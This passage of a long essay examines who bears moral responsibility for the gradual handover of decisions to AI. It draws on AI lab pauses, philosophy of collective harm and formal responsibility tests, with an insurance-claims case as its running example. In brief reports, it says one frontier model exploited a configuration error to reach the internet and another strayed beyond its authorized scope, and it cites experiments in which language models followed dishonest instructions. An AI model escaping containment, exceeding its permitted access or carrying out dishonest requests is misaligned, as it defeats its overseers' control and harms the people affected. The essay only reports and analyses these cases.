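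The argument from concentrated power is roughly that a few AI companies decide the handover, along with the governments that permit it. On this view, the companies determine what AI systems can do, and that determines how many decisions anyone could hand to them. If a handful of executives can agree in an afternoon on how fast a technology develops, it seems odd to say that no one controls its effects.

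The companies have also shown that they can stop. In its August 31 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that for several weeks it had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model learns by trial and error. In September, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1, after a pause of 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

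Anthropic went further. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of building a model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research continued during it.

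For an individual training run or release, these were decisions in the full sense, because someone considered an option, had the power to refuse it, and gave something up by refusing. OpenAI's pause doesn't fit the view that competition leaves companies no choice.

### Control over one's own steps

The obvious reply is that each company controlled its own steps but not the overall handover. Like the railway, OpenAI decided a question about its own operations. It considered whether it could keep its models contained, and resumed training once it thought it could. People outside the company had little part in this decision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) shows that OpenAI disclosed the resumption on October 23, about three weeks after it happened.

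People inside the companies give the same reply. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of the whole frontier. In this report's terms, they were saying that nobody meets the condition of power.

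*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) sets out a plan with the same structure. Anthropic could take only one of the plan's three steps by itself, admitting the outside evaluators. Common limits on the pace of progress require the other companies to cooperate, and global limits require the cooperation of governments, including authoritarian ones.

The people saying this have the most to gain from being believed, because "we can't do it alone" is a comfortable thing for a powerful company to say. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date, and Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. The newsletter also notes that the company released two new models on November 9. That is a fair reason to doubt how much Anthropic gave up, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could have held back anyone else.

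Rivals' behavior is better evidence. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile compilation of reactions to Amodei's second essay. It also quotes Amodei's view that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If that's right, a leading company that stopped for good would delay the frontier by only a few months, unless its example persuaded others to stop. Companies do seem to influence each other, given how quickly Altman matched the commitment on evaluators, but he could have chosen not to.

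Together, the American companies could do much more. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are 6 to 7 months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American companies closely, for example by training on the outputs of American models. A joint American slowdown would therefore leave Chinese companies with less to follow, and they might not overtake the American companies soon. These are one analyst's estimates of something hard to observe. If they are roughly correct, the usual excuse for not slowing down, that China would go ahead anyway, is weaker than most people in the debate assume.

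Companies could hold back the frontier if they agreed to, but they are not yet a body that can accept or refuse anything. Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. An agreement among competitors to produce less can break competition law even when its purpose is safety, so by November lawyers were offering the laboratories advice such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

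The companies have not clearly considered the overall handover as a choice either. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the worry about authoritarian states seems to apply only to a pause that China doesn't join, and would like Amodei to say whether a pause that included everyone would be desirable. Anthropic can have a well-considered policy about its own share of the handover without answering that question.

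On the same day, OpenAI came closer to describing the overall handover. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, may become relative to people. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that they don't think the laboratories alone should choose the limit. Altman's accompanying post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), says society "will have to decide", but society has no forum for making that decision. UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't explain what role government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

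The proposed limits resemble Quinn's remedy. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories agree not to pass a certain level of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, until they can monitor their models well enough. Such an agreement would be a stopping point that binds several parties at once, but the proposal isn't one yet. Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, and Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that there was no binding agreement and that his essay didn't name a first threshold. Altman also wants the limits to rise as confidence in safety grows. That is sensible if the confidence comes from new evidence, but it would be the self-torturer's mistake if each new limit seemed acceptable mainly because it was so close to the last one.

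The reply fails in one place, inside a single large company. Anthropic's executives can see from the company's own index how much of its research Claude leads, and they have the power to change it. Amodei has since called full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement in building the next model, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Its leaders chose this limit on how much they hand over to AI with the end of the process in mind. Safety work is exempt, and Tech Trenches complains, with some justification, that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. Still, someone does decide the whole for Anthropic's own research. Amodei can't decide it for other companies, so he wants Congress to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

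### Pace, product settings and authority

Almost all of these acts concern how capable AI systems become, and capability is only one factor in the overall handover. If OpenAI and Anthropic had permanently stopped training in September, the insurer's agent would have gone on settling claims, and its competitors could still have bought similar agents. Slower progress would limit which decisions people could hand over later, but it would not bring back the second check or give the handler a reason to start reading again.

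The largest developers have more direct control, through their products' settings. Suppose one developer's agent handles 60 percent of a country's household insurance claims, and the developer changes the default from asking first to accepting automatically. It knows roughly how many claims the change will affect, and it could leave the default alone. Customers can switch the setting back, but many won't. If the developer makes the change with that result in mind, it comes close to deciding, in one step, most of the handover in that line of insurance.

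So the argument from concentrated power works better for defaults than for training pauses, which is a little surprising because the pauses received much more attention. But the argument is limited even for defaults, since the developer in this example would not decide anything for hospitals or benefit offices that use other systems, or decide whether the regulator keeps requiring a signature.

### When declining to act is a choice

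The remaining candidates are governments, above all the American one. In late September 2026, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. A few days earlier, he had said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He knew about the issue, because the heads of the leading companies had publicly asked for a slower pace. His government had some means of bringing one about, and he refused.

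His refusal comes close to meeting all three conditions for the pace of frontier development in the United States. It is not final, because Congress could still overrule him by passing a law. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that the country could slow down alone without quickly losing its lead, so the refusal looks more like a choice than a necessity. It could also change. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says the hard questions are about what is feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries, but warns against assuming that political will must stay the same once AI starts to transform the world.

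In the early 1960s, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz drew a distinction that helps answer whether refusing to slow frontier AI development also counts as deciding the overall handover. They argued that people exercise power both by winning open disputes and by keeping questions from coming up for decision. They called the second nondecision-making and distinguished it from deciding not to act, which is an ordinary decision with a negative answer.

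Trump's refusal to slow AI development was a decision, and he can be asked to answer for it like any other. He risked a larger handover of authority to AI, perhaps knowingly. But he wasn't choosing how many decisions people should hand to AI across insurance, medicine and government, and Congress wasn't really being asked to choose that either. Of the five principles Amodei proposed for legislation, only the speed limit on self-improvement directly concerns how much AI systems do without people, and it does so only for AI research.

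The size of the handover looks more like a nondecision. If an industry association had persuaded regulators never to ask who really decides claims, it would have used the kind of power that Bachrach and Baratz described, and we could hold it responsible. But Bachrach and Baratz also thought that established values and procedures can keep a question off the agenda without anyone acting to exclude it. An insurance regulator looks at insurance and a medical regulator at medicine, and legislators divided the work this way long before there was any AI to hand decisions to. This arrangement leaves out the total handover, although nobody designed it to. To show that someone decided the handover by keeping it off the agenda, a critic would have to identify who did so and show that they knew what they were excluding.

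## What individual developers, operators, regulators and users can be held responsible for

Thompson thinks that we can identify more of the people responsible when we describe outcomes more specifically. If we ask who caused the environmental damage from the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, we may find no individual who counts as a cause on a strict test. We have a better chance if we ask who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, even if nobody decided on or caused the overall handover of insurance claims to AI, somebody at the insurer signed the memo that ended the second check, and we can find out what that person knew when signing it.

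Thompson's criteria apply to persons, but three of the four parties in the insurance case are organizations, so we have to identify individuals within them. Suppose that a product manager at the developer approved the mode in which the agent acts without asking, a claims director at the insurer ended the second check, and an official at the regulator drafted the exemption for claims under $1,000. The fourth party, the handler, found her setting without anyone's help.

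### What each of them did, knew and could have done

Thompson starts from the usual test, under which a person's act or omission is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. A person who meets this test is one causal factor among many. To call her *the* cause, or even a major one, we must also decide what we expect of someone in her position. An oil executive may have contributed less to a blowout than the rig workers, but if he neglected his duties, we can still call him one of its most important causes. The volitional criterion is whether the person could have done otherwise, which can be a matter of degree.

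| | Caused | Knew or should have known | Could have done instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Insurers could run the agent without approving each decision | People tend to stop checking a system that is nearly always right | Made asking first the default; shown insurers how often anyone opened a claim |
| Claims director | No second person looked at a decision | Only one reader was left, and a low correction rate can mean a careless checker | Kept the second check for a random sample; made the first check compulsory |
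| Official | Nobody had to sign a small refusal | Insurers would probably automate whatever they no longer had to sign | Exempted payments but not refusals; set an end date |
| Handler | Nobody read an ordinary small claim | The setting would apply to future claims, including unusual ones | Asked her manager; left the setting off; read a few claims a day |

Causal contributions don't divide neatly among these people. In the earlier example of two checkers, the share of missed errors rises from 4 to 20 percent when the claims director ends the second check, then to 100 percent when the handler stops reading. Counted in the order they were made, the director's decision added 16 percentage points and the handler's added 80. But if the director had kept the second check, the share would have been only 20 percent after the handler stopped reading. So if either woman alone had decided otherwise,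 the share would now be 80 points lower. Measured this way, their contributions add up to 160 points, although the total rise was only 96.

By the causal criterion, then, both are involved, but how much to blame each of them depends on what they could foresee and control. The director expected only the rise to 20 percent. If she was at fault, it was for relying on a single reader without doing anything to keep that reader in place. The handler's responsibility depends on when she stopped reading. If she was already clicking "accept" without looking by the two hundredth proposal, the setting changed very little, and she is responsible for a habit that grew over several months. It is harder to blame her for a habit than for a decision, because she may never have had an occasion to ask herself whether to continue.

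### "Someone else would have done it"

The product manager can point out that if he hadn't approved the new mode, a competitor would have sold insurers an agent that acts without asking. Thompson calls this the excuse from alternative cause. He concedes that in organizations, where people are easily replaced, someone else often would have done the same thing. But everyone who would have been responsible in the product manager's place could use the same excuse, including his counterpart at the competitor, so accepting it would leave no one responsible.

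Thompson therefore relaxes the causal criterion. An act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of other sufficient acts. He takes this rule from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and later writers have made it more precise.

His argument shows that accepting the excuse leaves no one responsible for such outcomes, but not that the excuse is wrong. Someone who already believes that no one is responsible will accept that conclusion. A plainer answer is that the excuse is about what others would have done, when the question is what this person did. A thief who takes an unlocked bicycle has stolen it, even if another thief would have taken it an hour later.

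The same facts can serve better as a justification. Perhaps the competitor would have offered no ask-first mode, so insurers are safer with this developer in the market. In that case the product manager is claiming to have improved matters, and we can check this by looking at whether he made asking first the default or put it in a menu that few customers open.

### "I didn't know"

Thompson argues that ignorance excuses a person only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. If an executive should have known that drilling crews were likely to skip procedures, for example because the company rewarded them for finishing fast, he can be responsible even if he didn't foresee which crew would skip which procedure. Thompson thinks some patterns of fault are so common in organizations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. How much care we can demand depends partly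 on how much is at stake for society and on whether blame would make people more careful.

The claims director could have predicted that a person who accepts hundreds of unchanged proposals in a row will eventually stop reading them, even if she could not have predicted that this handler would find that setting in March. The product manager was in an even better position to predict this, because he could compare many insurers and see how long approval usually lasts. If he chose not to collect those figures so that he could later say he hadn't seen them, his ignorance was deliberate and does not excuse him.

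The handler has the best claim to this excuse, at least if nobody told her that the second check had ended. Hormio (2017), in *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*, a dissertation on responsibility for climate change, argues that institutions that can process a lot of information have a greater duty to know than individuals do. Institutions also influence what individuals know, and Hormio thinks this can excuse them from blame as individuals. An insurer that doesn't tell its handlers about its other safeguards takes on some of the responsibility the handlers would otherwise bear.

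The excuse is stronger for the overall handover than for any single step. By the autumn of 2026, all four could have read that many other organizations were handing decisions to AI. But the claims director couldn't have known what her own step would add to the total without knowing which checks banks, clinics and other insurers still had in place, and no one publishes that. A competent claims director also doesn't learn on the job to expect this pattern of fault.

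### "I had no choice"

Officials who say they had no choice usually mean, according to Thompson, that they didn't choose the range of options they faced, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. Having limited options doesn't remove responsibility, but we have to identify which alternatives were realistically available. Regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, Thompson writes, but they had the authority to demand safety spending in proportion to the risk.

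The claims director may be unable to afford the second check on every claim if all her competitors have dropped it. Checking one claim in twenty would cost about a twentieth as much, and would probably reveal within weeks that the handler had stopped reading. So competition can excuse her for ending the full check, but not for leaving nothing in its place.

The handler may have far fewer options. If checking a claim properly takes ten minutes, she can check 48 in an eight-hour day. If her target is 300, she has 96 seconds for each and can't do the job she formally holds. She could have complained, and perhaps she should have. But most of the responsibility for the unread claims belongs to whoever set the target. When "I had no choice" is a good excuse, it usually points an investigator to someone who did have a choice, so it is more useful than the claim that anyone would have done the same.

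### Contributions too small to matter

All four could accept this criticism of their own steps and still deny any responsibility for the overall handover. Each can say that her step makes no difference among the millions that people are taking. Philosophers have argued about this defense since 1975, when Jonathan Glover described a gang of bandits who attack a village at lunchtime.

A hundred bandits raid a hundred villagers, each of whom has a plate of a hundred beans. In the first raid, every bandit eats one villager's lunch. The bandits feel guilty, so when they return a week later, each takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, and the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), but the villagers are just as hungry as after the first raid.

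Glover concluded that we should treat each bandit's harm as a fraction of the total rather than as zero. He called this rule the Principle of Divisibility, according to Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021). The 100 bandits take 10,000 beans in total, so each is responsible for taking 100 beans, or one lunch.

Equal shares suit the bandits because beans are easy to count and each man takes the same number, but they work less well in other cases. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) discusses five people who together save 25 lives when four people would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person gets more credit for staying than for leaving to save someone else who would otherwise die, which can't be right. Similarly, an equal split between the two checkers would assign each woman 48 points of missed errors, which matches neither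 what she foresaw nor what would have changed if she had acted differently.

In 1984, Derek Parfit gave an example without countable beans, the Harmless Torturers. As Nefsky recounts it in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, the machine works like the one in Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, but a thousand people each turn the dial one notch and someone else suffers. Parfit argued that an act that harms no one can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky asks what makes an act part of the set. If one torturer's notch makes no difference to the pain, he can say that the other 999 hurt the victim.

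*Responsibility for Climate Change* (Francis, 2020) reports Nefsky's answer to the possible reply that every notch does real harm, just too little for anyone to feel. Nefsky's example is a factory whose pollution gives each person on Earth one molecule of a toxin. The factory emits the same molecules whether or not other factories pollute, and if it is the only one, nobody falls ill. It is hard to see why the same molecule should count as a harm when other factories pollute but not when none do.

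This objection is weaker against steps toward a handover, because a step's effect depends heavily on the steps around it. Ending a second check causes a 16-point loss when the first checker is still reading and an 80-point loss when she isn't. But the objection shows that we can't calculate anyone's share of the overall handover from her step alone.

### Triggers

Kagan thinks most cases of this kind contain a hidden trigger. A butcher, for example, might order chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on his orders, but about one in 25 leads him to order another crate. A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens he has sold therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so the expected harm of her purchase is one chicken's suffering. The expected harm is the same for any crate size, because with crates of *T* chickens she has a 1/*T* chance of affecting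 *T* of them.

Kagan then makes the correction that whether a purchase changes the butcher's order depends on the day's final total, not on the buyer's place in line. If 67 people buy chickens that day, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two if any one of them, including the fiftieth, had stayed at home. If exactly 50 people buy, he also orders two, but he would have ordered only one if any one of them had stayed at home.

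Insurers may be in a similar position. Suppose a hundred of them each send four trainees a year to a college that teaches claims assessment in classes of 20, and the college cancels one class for every 20 unfilled places. If the number of insurers that stop sending trainees is a multiple of five, any one of them could have saved a class by continuing; otherwise, no single insurer could have. An insurer that can't guess the total therefore has a one in five chance of closing a class of 20. Its expected effect is four lost places, the same number it withdrew, so it can't treat its effect as zero. An insurer that withdraws when few classes remain may do far more damage than its share, because closing the last class also removes the industry's only source of new assessors.

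Nefsky takes seriously two objections to Kagan from the philosopher Mark Budolfson. The first is about slack in the system. Richard Yetter Chappell explains in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post defending the expected-value approach, that we might learn enough about the buffers in a supply chain to be confident that we are nowhere near a trigger. If the college will run half-empty classes for years to protect its reputation, one insurer's withdrawal almost certainly won't cause a closure. Kagan accepts the principle. A shopper who knew for certain that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day would do no expected harm by buying the sixty-seventh.

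The other objection is that even if one driver's trip pushes greenhouse gases past some dangerous level, other people's trips would have done so a moment later. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, thinks a single trip could then matter only if global emissions peaked exactly at such a level, so that nobody else would have crossed it. She considers this highly unlikely.

While more and more insurers are automating, one that holds out only delays the closure of the next training class until another insurer stops sending trainees. But if the number that have stopped levels off, there is a one in five chance that it does so at a multiple of five, the point at which a class closes. In that case, any one of those insurers could have kept a class open for good by continuing to send trainees. So how much responsibility an insurer bears for the loss of the profession depends on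 whether adoption levels off or continues until hardly anyone trains assessors, which the insurer doesn't control and probably can't predict.

Nefsky has a further worry that applies even if the calculation comes out as Kagan hopes. She compares Ms. Lavish, who heats an indoor pool and drives her SUV for fun most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who lives in a tiny apartment and occasionally drives her grandmother's old car to the woods. One of Green's trips can produce the same emissions and expected harm as one of Lavish's. If the calculation shows that Lavish's drive is wrong, it shows that Green's is wrong too, which seems too harsh.

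The same goes for an insurer that has automated a hundred kinds of decision and a village clinic that has automated only its appointment book. The clinic's one step may add as much to the overall handover as any one of the insurer's. If we think that only the insurer has gone too far, we must be judging its whole record. Nefsky concludes that we need what she calls an imperfect view, named after imperfect duties, which leave people some latitude about when and how to fulfill them. On this view, a party might have a duty to keep human judgment in a fair part of its work but no duty to refuse any particular step.

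### Imperceptible increments

Triggers don't help with the torturers, since by assumption no notch makes a perceptible difference. Kagan argues that such cases are impossible. With the machine off, the victim says he is not in pain. If no notch makes a perceptible difference, he must say the same at the first notch, the second, and so on up to the thousandth. But at the thousandth he is plainly in agony, so at least one notch must feel different from the one before.

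The argument is valid if the victim's answers depend only on how he feels. It is less convincing if "in pain" has no sharp boundary, so that he would hesitate over a long stretch in the middle or give different answers on different days. Chappell had already considered such cases in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a response to Nefsky. He maintains that either many contributions make very small differences or a few trigger large ones. Which of these is true makes little difference to a calculation of expected harm.

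Some of what people lose in a handover is more like pain than like crates of chickens. Take the owner who automates one type of claim each week. Asked every Friday whether she could still recognize a bad decision, she would say yes in the first week and no in the last, but she might say "probably" for two years in between. Chappell's view implies that she lost a little understanding in each of those weeks or a lot in a few of them. Her uncertainty about which happened doesn't show that she lost none.

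Most steps that remove a review are closer to triggers. Kagan imagines a butcher's counter with a light that flashes yellow when the next purchase will cause a new order. Supermarkets have no such light, so shoppers have to work with averages, but someone inside an organization can often find out whether she is the last person reading. That difference matters for blame, because a handler who knows she is the last reader also knows that the review ends if she stops. She can't plead that she contributed little to that outcome, although her contribution to the handover across all of society remains tiny.

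### Complicity without a common project

A person might also share responsibility for what a group does, regardless of how much difference she makes herself. The philosopher Christopher Kutz developed this idea in *Complicity* (2000). As Nefsky explains it, Kutz holds that people act together when each intends to do her part in a collective project, and that each is then accountable for what they do and for its consequences. If two friends go on a picnic and one spreads the blanket over a bed of flowers while the other is fetching drinks, both owe the gardener something, perhaps an apology or help with the cost. The friend who was fetching drinks did nothing wrong, but she shares this obligation because it was her picnic too.

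This theory fits the people inside the insurance company well. The product manager, the claims director and the handler all intend to do their part in settling claims with the agent, so if it wrongly refuses to pay for a burst pipe, all three owe the customer some response, even if none was at fault. The theory may not apply to the official. He wanted insurers to settle small claims quickly, but he was writing a rule for every insurer, not doing his part in this company's project.

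The overall handover has no such project behind it. The insurer, a bank and a hospital may all buy AI agents in the same month without any intention in common. Kutz calls damage of this type an unstructured collective harm and admits that his basic account doesn't cover it. There have been several attempts to extend the account:

- *A project of prevention.* Nefsky considers the idea that people who cause harm separately often have the chance to prevent it together. Insurers could agree to keep a human reader, for example, and one that refused would be declining to take part.
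- *Quasi-participation.* Hormio argues that members of an unorganized group can have a "quasi-participatory" intention. Francis applies the idea to people who identify with what a group is doing and see themselves as taking part, even though nobody coordinates them.
- *Simple participation.* Wieland and van Oeveren, whose proposal Nefsky (2023) examines in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, require no intention at all. It is enough to add to the underlying quantity that causes the harm once enough other people add to it too.

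The quasi-participation view assigns responsibility to the chief executive who tells investors that his company is part of the AI revolution. It assigns none to the handler, who only wanted fewer clicks, and perhaps that is right. But it also assigns none to an executive who automates just as much and never talks about it, and it is strange that he should avoid responsibility by keeping quiet.

Simple participation includes everyone in the insurance case, since each of them added to the number of decisions that no person reviews. Nefsky objects that the view, as Wieland and van Oeveren state it, includes too much because it covers groups that are merely possible. A person would then have a reason not to walk down a quiet street, because people would be crushed if the whole city did so at once. Nefsky would limit the view to groups that might really form. The handover easily meets that condition,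 because the group already exists.

Nefsky's deeper objection applies to all three proposals. Telling people to do their part in preventing a harm doesn't answer them if they suspect it is useless. If we reply that taking part expresses concern, they could express it just as well by signing an open letter and dropping the check anyway. Nefsky concludes that we first have to show how one person's act can help. She thinks an act can contribute to a result without making the difference between one result and another. *What is the point of helping?* (2019) argues that even if we sometimes have a reason to act when we seem unable to make a difference, it can't be the reason Nefsky gives.

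An argument from fairness avoids some of these difficulties. The philosopher Garrett Cullity argues that when a group has a duty and some members are working to fulfill it, it is unfair for the others to leave the work to them. An insurer that trains no one and hires experienced handlers from competitors that do treats those competitors unfairly, and the four trainees it did not take on are a real missing contribution. Cullity accepts that the argument does not count against an insurer in an industry where nobody is training anyone, so the argument loses its force just as the handover nears completion.

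Parties with no shared project can be complicit, but only in a weak sense. Hormio describes complicity as a form of liability that doesn't always involve blame and sometimes calls only for regret. That seems about right for the insurer's part in what happens at banks and hospitals. The insurer should acknowledge its part and answer questions about it, but it hasn't wronged the hospital's patients.

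### How delegation changes what people ask for

So far the four people have had decent motives and delegation has changed only who decides, but it may also change how people behave. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of experiments in which people instructed machines to perform tasks where cheating paid. *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (Scientific American, 2025) describes one task in which cheating meant reporting a higher die roll than the real one. Honest reports would average 3.5 over many rolls, while someone who always claimed a six would average 6.

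The experimenters varied how people gave their instructions. Some chose whether the machine would learn from accurate data or data biased toward high numbers. Others set a general goal somewhere between honesty and profit. Both methods let people get the machine to cheat without telling it to, and people using either one sought more cheating. This was true whether they chose to delegate or had to. One participant told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "But if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

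A claims director who tells an agent to "keep payouts under control" is giving the same sort of instruction. If the agent starts refusing valid claims, she can say, in a sense truthfully, that she never asked for that. On Thompson's view of ignorance, this defence shouldn't help her much, because a competent director should expect a vague instruction backed by a financial reward to lead to such refusals.

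Köbis and colleagues also compared giving instructions to machines with giving them to people. Participants who gave instructions in ordinary language did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. But the language models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest requests. Explicit prohibitions written for the specific task reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. A human claims handler told to refuse valid claims might have objected or called the regulator, so removing her may also remove a safeguard that no one had listed as a check.

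These experiments test single tasks, not a cumulative transfer of authority. In the die-roll task, no participant removed a safeguard that another relied on, whereas the claims director and the handler each did this to the other. The experiments also measured what people asked for, which doesn't show how responsible they felt, since people can behave worse without feeling less responsible. Still, the results give us a reason to doubt that a director will take as much care when delegating a decision as when making it herself.

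### What remains after everyone has answered

Suppose an investigator takes all of this into account and criticizes the product manager for the default setting, the claims director for keeping no sample, the official for exempting refusals as well as payments, and the handler for not asking anyone. Each criticism is fair, but each fault is fairly small. Thompson expects the investigator to be dissatisfied. He argues that even after we have blamed and punished everyone as far as we justly can, the harm may exceed the sum of what the individuals did. He therefore turns to responsibility for how organizations are designed.

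The example of the two checkers shows how this can happen even when nobody hides anything. Suppose the insurer never told the handler that the second check had ended, and she reasonably assumed that someone would still check her claims after she did. She and the claims director then each expected a rise of 16 percentage points, so together they knowingly risked 32. The actual rise was 96, and neither had reason to expect the other 64.

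## Decision procedures that leave no one responsible

The other 64 points came from the way the two women's decisions combined. Philosophers and computer scientists study such combinations by modeling a decision procedure: the parties, the choices open to each, the order in which they act, and the rule that turns their choices into an outcome. In the simplest models every party knows the rule and acts freely, so nobody can use Thompson's excuses of ignorance or compulsion. Some procedures still leave no one responsible for a bad outcome. How many there are depends on what responsibility requires, and there are two main proposals.

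### Who could have prevented the outcome

Many philosophers have held that a person is morally responsible for something only if he could have done otherwise. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, turn this principle into an exact definition for parties who each act once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier parties did. A party is responsible for a bad outcome if

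1. the outcome happens, and
2. given what the earlier parties did, this party had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the later parties did.

This is the counterfactual test. It is more demanding than the principle, because people can often do otherwise without being able to guarantee anything. It is also a full definition, whereas the principle gives only one requirement, and even that is disputed. Mohsen and Naumov (2026) point out in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose 1969 paper is usually cited for the principle, constructed cases in which it fails.

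Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit him from behind and broke his neck, though he recovered. The lorry was too heavy for its driver to stop in time, but the uncle could have avoided the collision by driving on. By the counterfactual test, he alone is responsible for it. The test identifies who had control over an outcome, which is different from who was at fault.

Jiang and Naumov give two further examples of how a procedure can go wrong. In one, two factories can each pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do. If both pollute, both are responsible, because each could have saved the fish by not polluting. This is diffusion of responsibility, and the worry is that each factory will blame the other.

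The other example is clemency. In many American states, the governor can spare a prisoner on death row only if the state's clemency board agrees. Suppose the board refuses, the prisoner is executed, and a DNA test later shows that he was innocent. The board acted first and could not have guaranteed his survival, because the governor might still have refused if it had agreed. The governor could not overrule the board. So neither is responsible, which leaves a responsibility gap. Many people would still blame the board, because its refusal settled the outcome. Jiang and Naumov treat settling the outcome in this way as a separate form of responsibility, which philosophers call *seeing to it* that something happens.

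Either factory can save the fish by itself, because they die only if both factories pollute. The prisoner lives only if both officials support him, so neither official can save him alone. If claims at the insurer went unread only because all four people approved their steps, the insurance case resembles the river, and each of the four can point to the other three. But most steps in the overall handover are not needed in this way. If one insurer keeps its human handlers, the others can still go ahead, so its position is closer to that of an official on the clemency board.

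### Who helped to bring it about

Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, don't require that a party could have prevented the outcome. They hold a party responsible if its act was a cause of the outcome and it had an alternative that was less likely to be one. (They also require that the party be capable of planning and of telling right from wrong, and assume that everyone in their models is.)

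For causation they use the NESS test, the more precise version of the rule that Thompson took from Hart and Honoré. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) sets out the steps. We find a set of events that all occurred and were together enough to produce the outcome, then remove the act from the set. If the remaining events are no longer enough, the act was a cause. The set doesn't have to contain everything that happened, so an act can be a cause even if the outcome would have happened without it.

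The other half of their test concerns what the party could expect. Each available choice has what Braham and van Hees call an avoidance potential, the probability that it will not be a cause of the outcome. A party whose act was a cause is responsible if another choice had a higher avoidance potential. An earlier paper, *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees 2009), also requires that the alternative be reasonable, so a bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint is not responsible for the robbery.

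This test can produce gaps too. Two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where, and there are two equally likely places. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to a café. Both choices contributed to the failure to meet, but neither friend had an option less likely to contribute to it, so neither is responsible under this test.

### Four insurers and a college

The tests give very different results for a small handover. Suppose a region has four insurers and one college that trains claims assessors. The insurers decide in turn, each seeing the earlier decisions, whether to delegate all their claims to AI agents (D) or hold on to human assessors (H). The college needs trainees from at least two insurers, so it closes if three or more delegate. Before long, even an insurer that held has nobody to hire, and the handover in that region is complete.

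It happens in five of the sixteen possible sequences:

| Choices in order | Responsible by the counterfactual test | Responsible by Braham and van Hees's test |
|---|---|---|
| DDDD | No one | All four |
| DDDH | No one | First, second and third |
| DDHD | Fourth | First, second and fourth |
| DHDD | Third and fourth | First, third and fourth |
| HDDD | Second, third and fourth | Second, third and fourth |

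The college stays open only if at least two insurers hold. In DDDD, the fourth insurer sees three delegations and can no longer save the college. The third could have held, but the fourth might then have delegated and closed the college anyway. A single hold from the first or second insurer would not have guaranteed that the college stayed open either. In HDDD, the first insurer held, so each of the others could have saved the college by holding too.

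Under the counterfactual test, no one is responsible when every insurer delegates, but three insurers are responsible when only the first refuses. When one insurer refuses, the insurers after it become able to prevent the outcome, so they are responsible if they don't.

If the four insurers decided without knowing what the others were doing, none of them could guarantee the college's survival, and the counterfactual test would leave no one responsible in any of the five cases. If they can see the earlier choices, this happens in only two of the cases. This is some reason to make organizations publish which decisions they have handed to AI, even if nobody has the power to stop the handovers.

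### Why the tests disagree

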